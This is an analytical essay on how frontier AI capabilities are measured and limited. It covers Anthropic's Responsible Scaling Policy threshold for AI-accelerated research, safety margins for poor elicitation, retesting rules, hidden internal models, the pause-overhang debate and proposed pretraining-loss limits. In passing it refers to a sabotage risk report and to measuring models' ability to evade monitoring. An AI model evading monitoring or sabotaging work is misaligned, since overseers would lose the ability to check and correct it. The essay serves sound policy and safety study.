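The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters under Anthropic's new threshold. The July 2026 version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* no longer refers to an entry-level researcher. The threshold is now met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities are improving at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research. The second condition also requires that automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

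Measuring the pace of progress avoids part of the elicitation problem, because Anthropic's staff are already trying to get as much as they can out of their models, and an ability they haven't found can't speed up their research. But the measurement may come too late, since progress has to speed up before anyone can measure it (although the policy also counts an expected doubling). The pace of progress also doesn't show what a criminal could do with the same model.

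Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold it had told investors it "may imminently meet". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thinks the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

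Cotra also argues that a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds, and an example in Anthropic's policy shows why. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the pace would mean two years of progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement. If compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to improve 27-fold that year, which is three years of progress at the old pace.

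Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that it matters as much as their labour:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Tripling the pace with the same experiment compute then takes 9 times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find, so she guesses that AI must now be making each researcher about 10 times as fast. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times. The two figures are close, but METR treats those polls as very loose evidence, and her estimate depends on the square root. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a speed-up of less than 5 times would be enough. Still, the calculation shows how staff could feel ten times as fast while their models improve only twice as fast.

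With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, whether Anthropic must act now depends on the burden of proof. It should already be acting if it must do so unless it can show that the pace is below 2, but it can wait if it must act only once someone has shown that the pace is above 2. The policy doesn't specify in advance which standard applies, and a model counts as "highly capable" only when Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold. That conclusion also triggers the policy's requirement for an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, though Anthropic can choose to have one sooner, as it did with METR.

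### Margins and repeat tests

If better elicitation could raise a model's score, a rule that compares the measured score with a danger threshold is too lenient. The obvious correction is a safety margin:

measured ability × k < dangerous ability

Here k is the largest factor by which better elicitation could plausibly improve the result. In AISI's hacking tests, a larger token budget lengthened the tasks that the best models could reliably complete from about 2 hours to 14, so k would be at least 7 for a test with the smaller budget. With a k of 7, a tester could rule out a 40-hour attack only if the measured horizon was less than 6 hours. In Anthropic's code-speeding test, changing the harness alone improved the result by a factor of about 5, measured in expert hours. For a programming test with a good harness and a large budget, k might be close to 1.

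So no single margin suits every test. A company that set k at 7 everywhere would treat many harmless models as dangerous and restrict its customers for no benefit. A margin also doesn't solve the problem of a saturated test, because the measured ability is then only a lower bound, and multiplying it by 7 doesn't make it an upper bound.

One compromise is to apply the less burdensome precautions early. Anthropic did this by writing the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 without having decided that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's survey question also included a kind of margin, since it covered three months of further work on tools and harnesses.

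A margin shrinks as people find better ways to run a model. OpenAI tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings, months after its release. A sensible rule would therefore require new tests when a much better harness appears or when token prices fall far enough to make larger budgets practical. The tester could rerun a small set of the hardest tasks and repeat the full assessment only if the results changed.

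Anthropic's current policy doesn't quite do this. It commits the company to a risk report every three to six months, plus an extra analysis if the company publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed, or finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. A better harness for a model already on sale wouldn't trigger an extra analysis, so it might not be assessed until the next regular report, up to six months later. Earlier versions of the policy, however, called for a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Under its first safety framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

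The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025 to help companies comply, asks for a safety margin that allows for poor elicitation and for improvements after testing. It also asks companies to update their reports to regulators if new tools or more inference compute materially change what a model can do. The code lets each company choose the size of its margin. That is understandable because the margin needed varies so much, but it makes the requirement hard to enforce.

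### Models that outsiders can't test

Public tests can't set an upper bound on the abilities of models that only a company's staff can use. METR's assessment included such models, dating each by the day most employees got access to it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. With the internal models included, the faster pace looks sustained.

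METR saw the internal models' benchmark scores but neither requested nor received access to the models, so it couldn't check whether a better harness would have raised the scores. Its assessment therefore can't set an upper bound on what those models can do.

The gap inside a company may also be larger than a comparison of models suggests. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies have stronger models than the public does and use something like 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users. That figure is rough, but even the same model can do more with far more computing power.

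Anthropic's policy covers some internal models, including any it uses for large-scale research without human involvement. Outsiders still learn about these models mainly from the company. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new risk reports as more transparent but notes that they largely rely on self-reporting. Anthropic now promises, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. It also proposes to publish how it allocates its computing power, a subject close to that of the check it cut from METR's assessment.

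### Would a pause make the overhang worse?

If nobody can show that the next model is safe, one response is to stop training new ones until testers catch up. An old objection is that a pause would store up progress and then release it all at once. The argument has four premises:

1. A pause stops companies from training stronger models, but chips, algorithms and data keep improving.
2. When the pause ends, companies can use everything that has accumulated.
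3. A sudden jump is more dangerous than the same progress in small steps, because people have no chance to learn from the models in between.
4. The safety work done during the pause doesn't make up for this.

The first premise depends on what the pause covers. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models' ability rose by 0.55 units a year, and that about 0.3 of this would have continued with training compute fixed, which leaves roughly 0.25 for compute. If a two-year pause also stops algorithmic research while chips accumulate as before, ability jumps by 0.5 units when the pause ends, almost a year's progress. Without the pause it would have risen by 1.1, so it is still about 13 months behind. But if researchers spend those two years improving algorithms on small models, the jump could be the full 1.1, and ability would soon reach the level it would have had without the pause.

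Companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train on them, which would reduce the jump. New training runs take months, so the release wouldn't be instantaneous.

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for other technologies that had jumped back to their old trend after a pause, and found no clear examples. That is some evidence against the second premise. But AI may be an exception, because its main input, chips, has other uses and could keep improving for other customers throughout a pause. Parts made specifically for skyscrapers, by contrast, don't keep improving when no one is building skyscrapers.

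The fourth premise seems to me the weakest. Testers would have two years to find good harnesses for existing models, write longer tasks and run the slow studies of human users. That would shrink the elicitation gap, and people would meanwhile learn to use what they already had. (It would also mean that a pause in training wouldn't freeze what AI can do.)

Thompson, a critic of slowing down, accepts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was sincere when he called in September for companies to "pace the frontier". But he thinks a slowdown would also give companies time to reduce their overhangs. If Thompson is right, a slowdown could shrink the adoption gap while the stock of unused chips grows, so whether it makes "the overhang" worse depends on which overhang you mean.

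The debate has since moved from whether to slow down to what a limit should measure. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text. Companies would commit not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

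Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that loss ignores everything a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
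|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Kaplan also objects that companies could shift the number by changing their training or the format of the test, and that a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. A model held at the limit could keep gaining ability through later training, much as o1's score turned out to be possible at GPT-4o's level of loss.

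A limit on training compute would have a similar weakness, since METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup in Anthropic's progress. Kaplan wants companies to track several things together: overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki's proposal already allowed for measurements other than loss, so their proposals are fairly similar. But measuring overall ability and the ability to evade monitoring requires tests that bring out the best a model can do, and companies would have to agree on the harness and budget for a common limit to mean the same thing for all of them.
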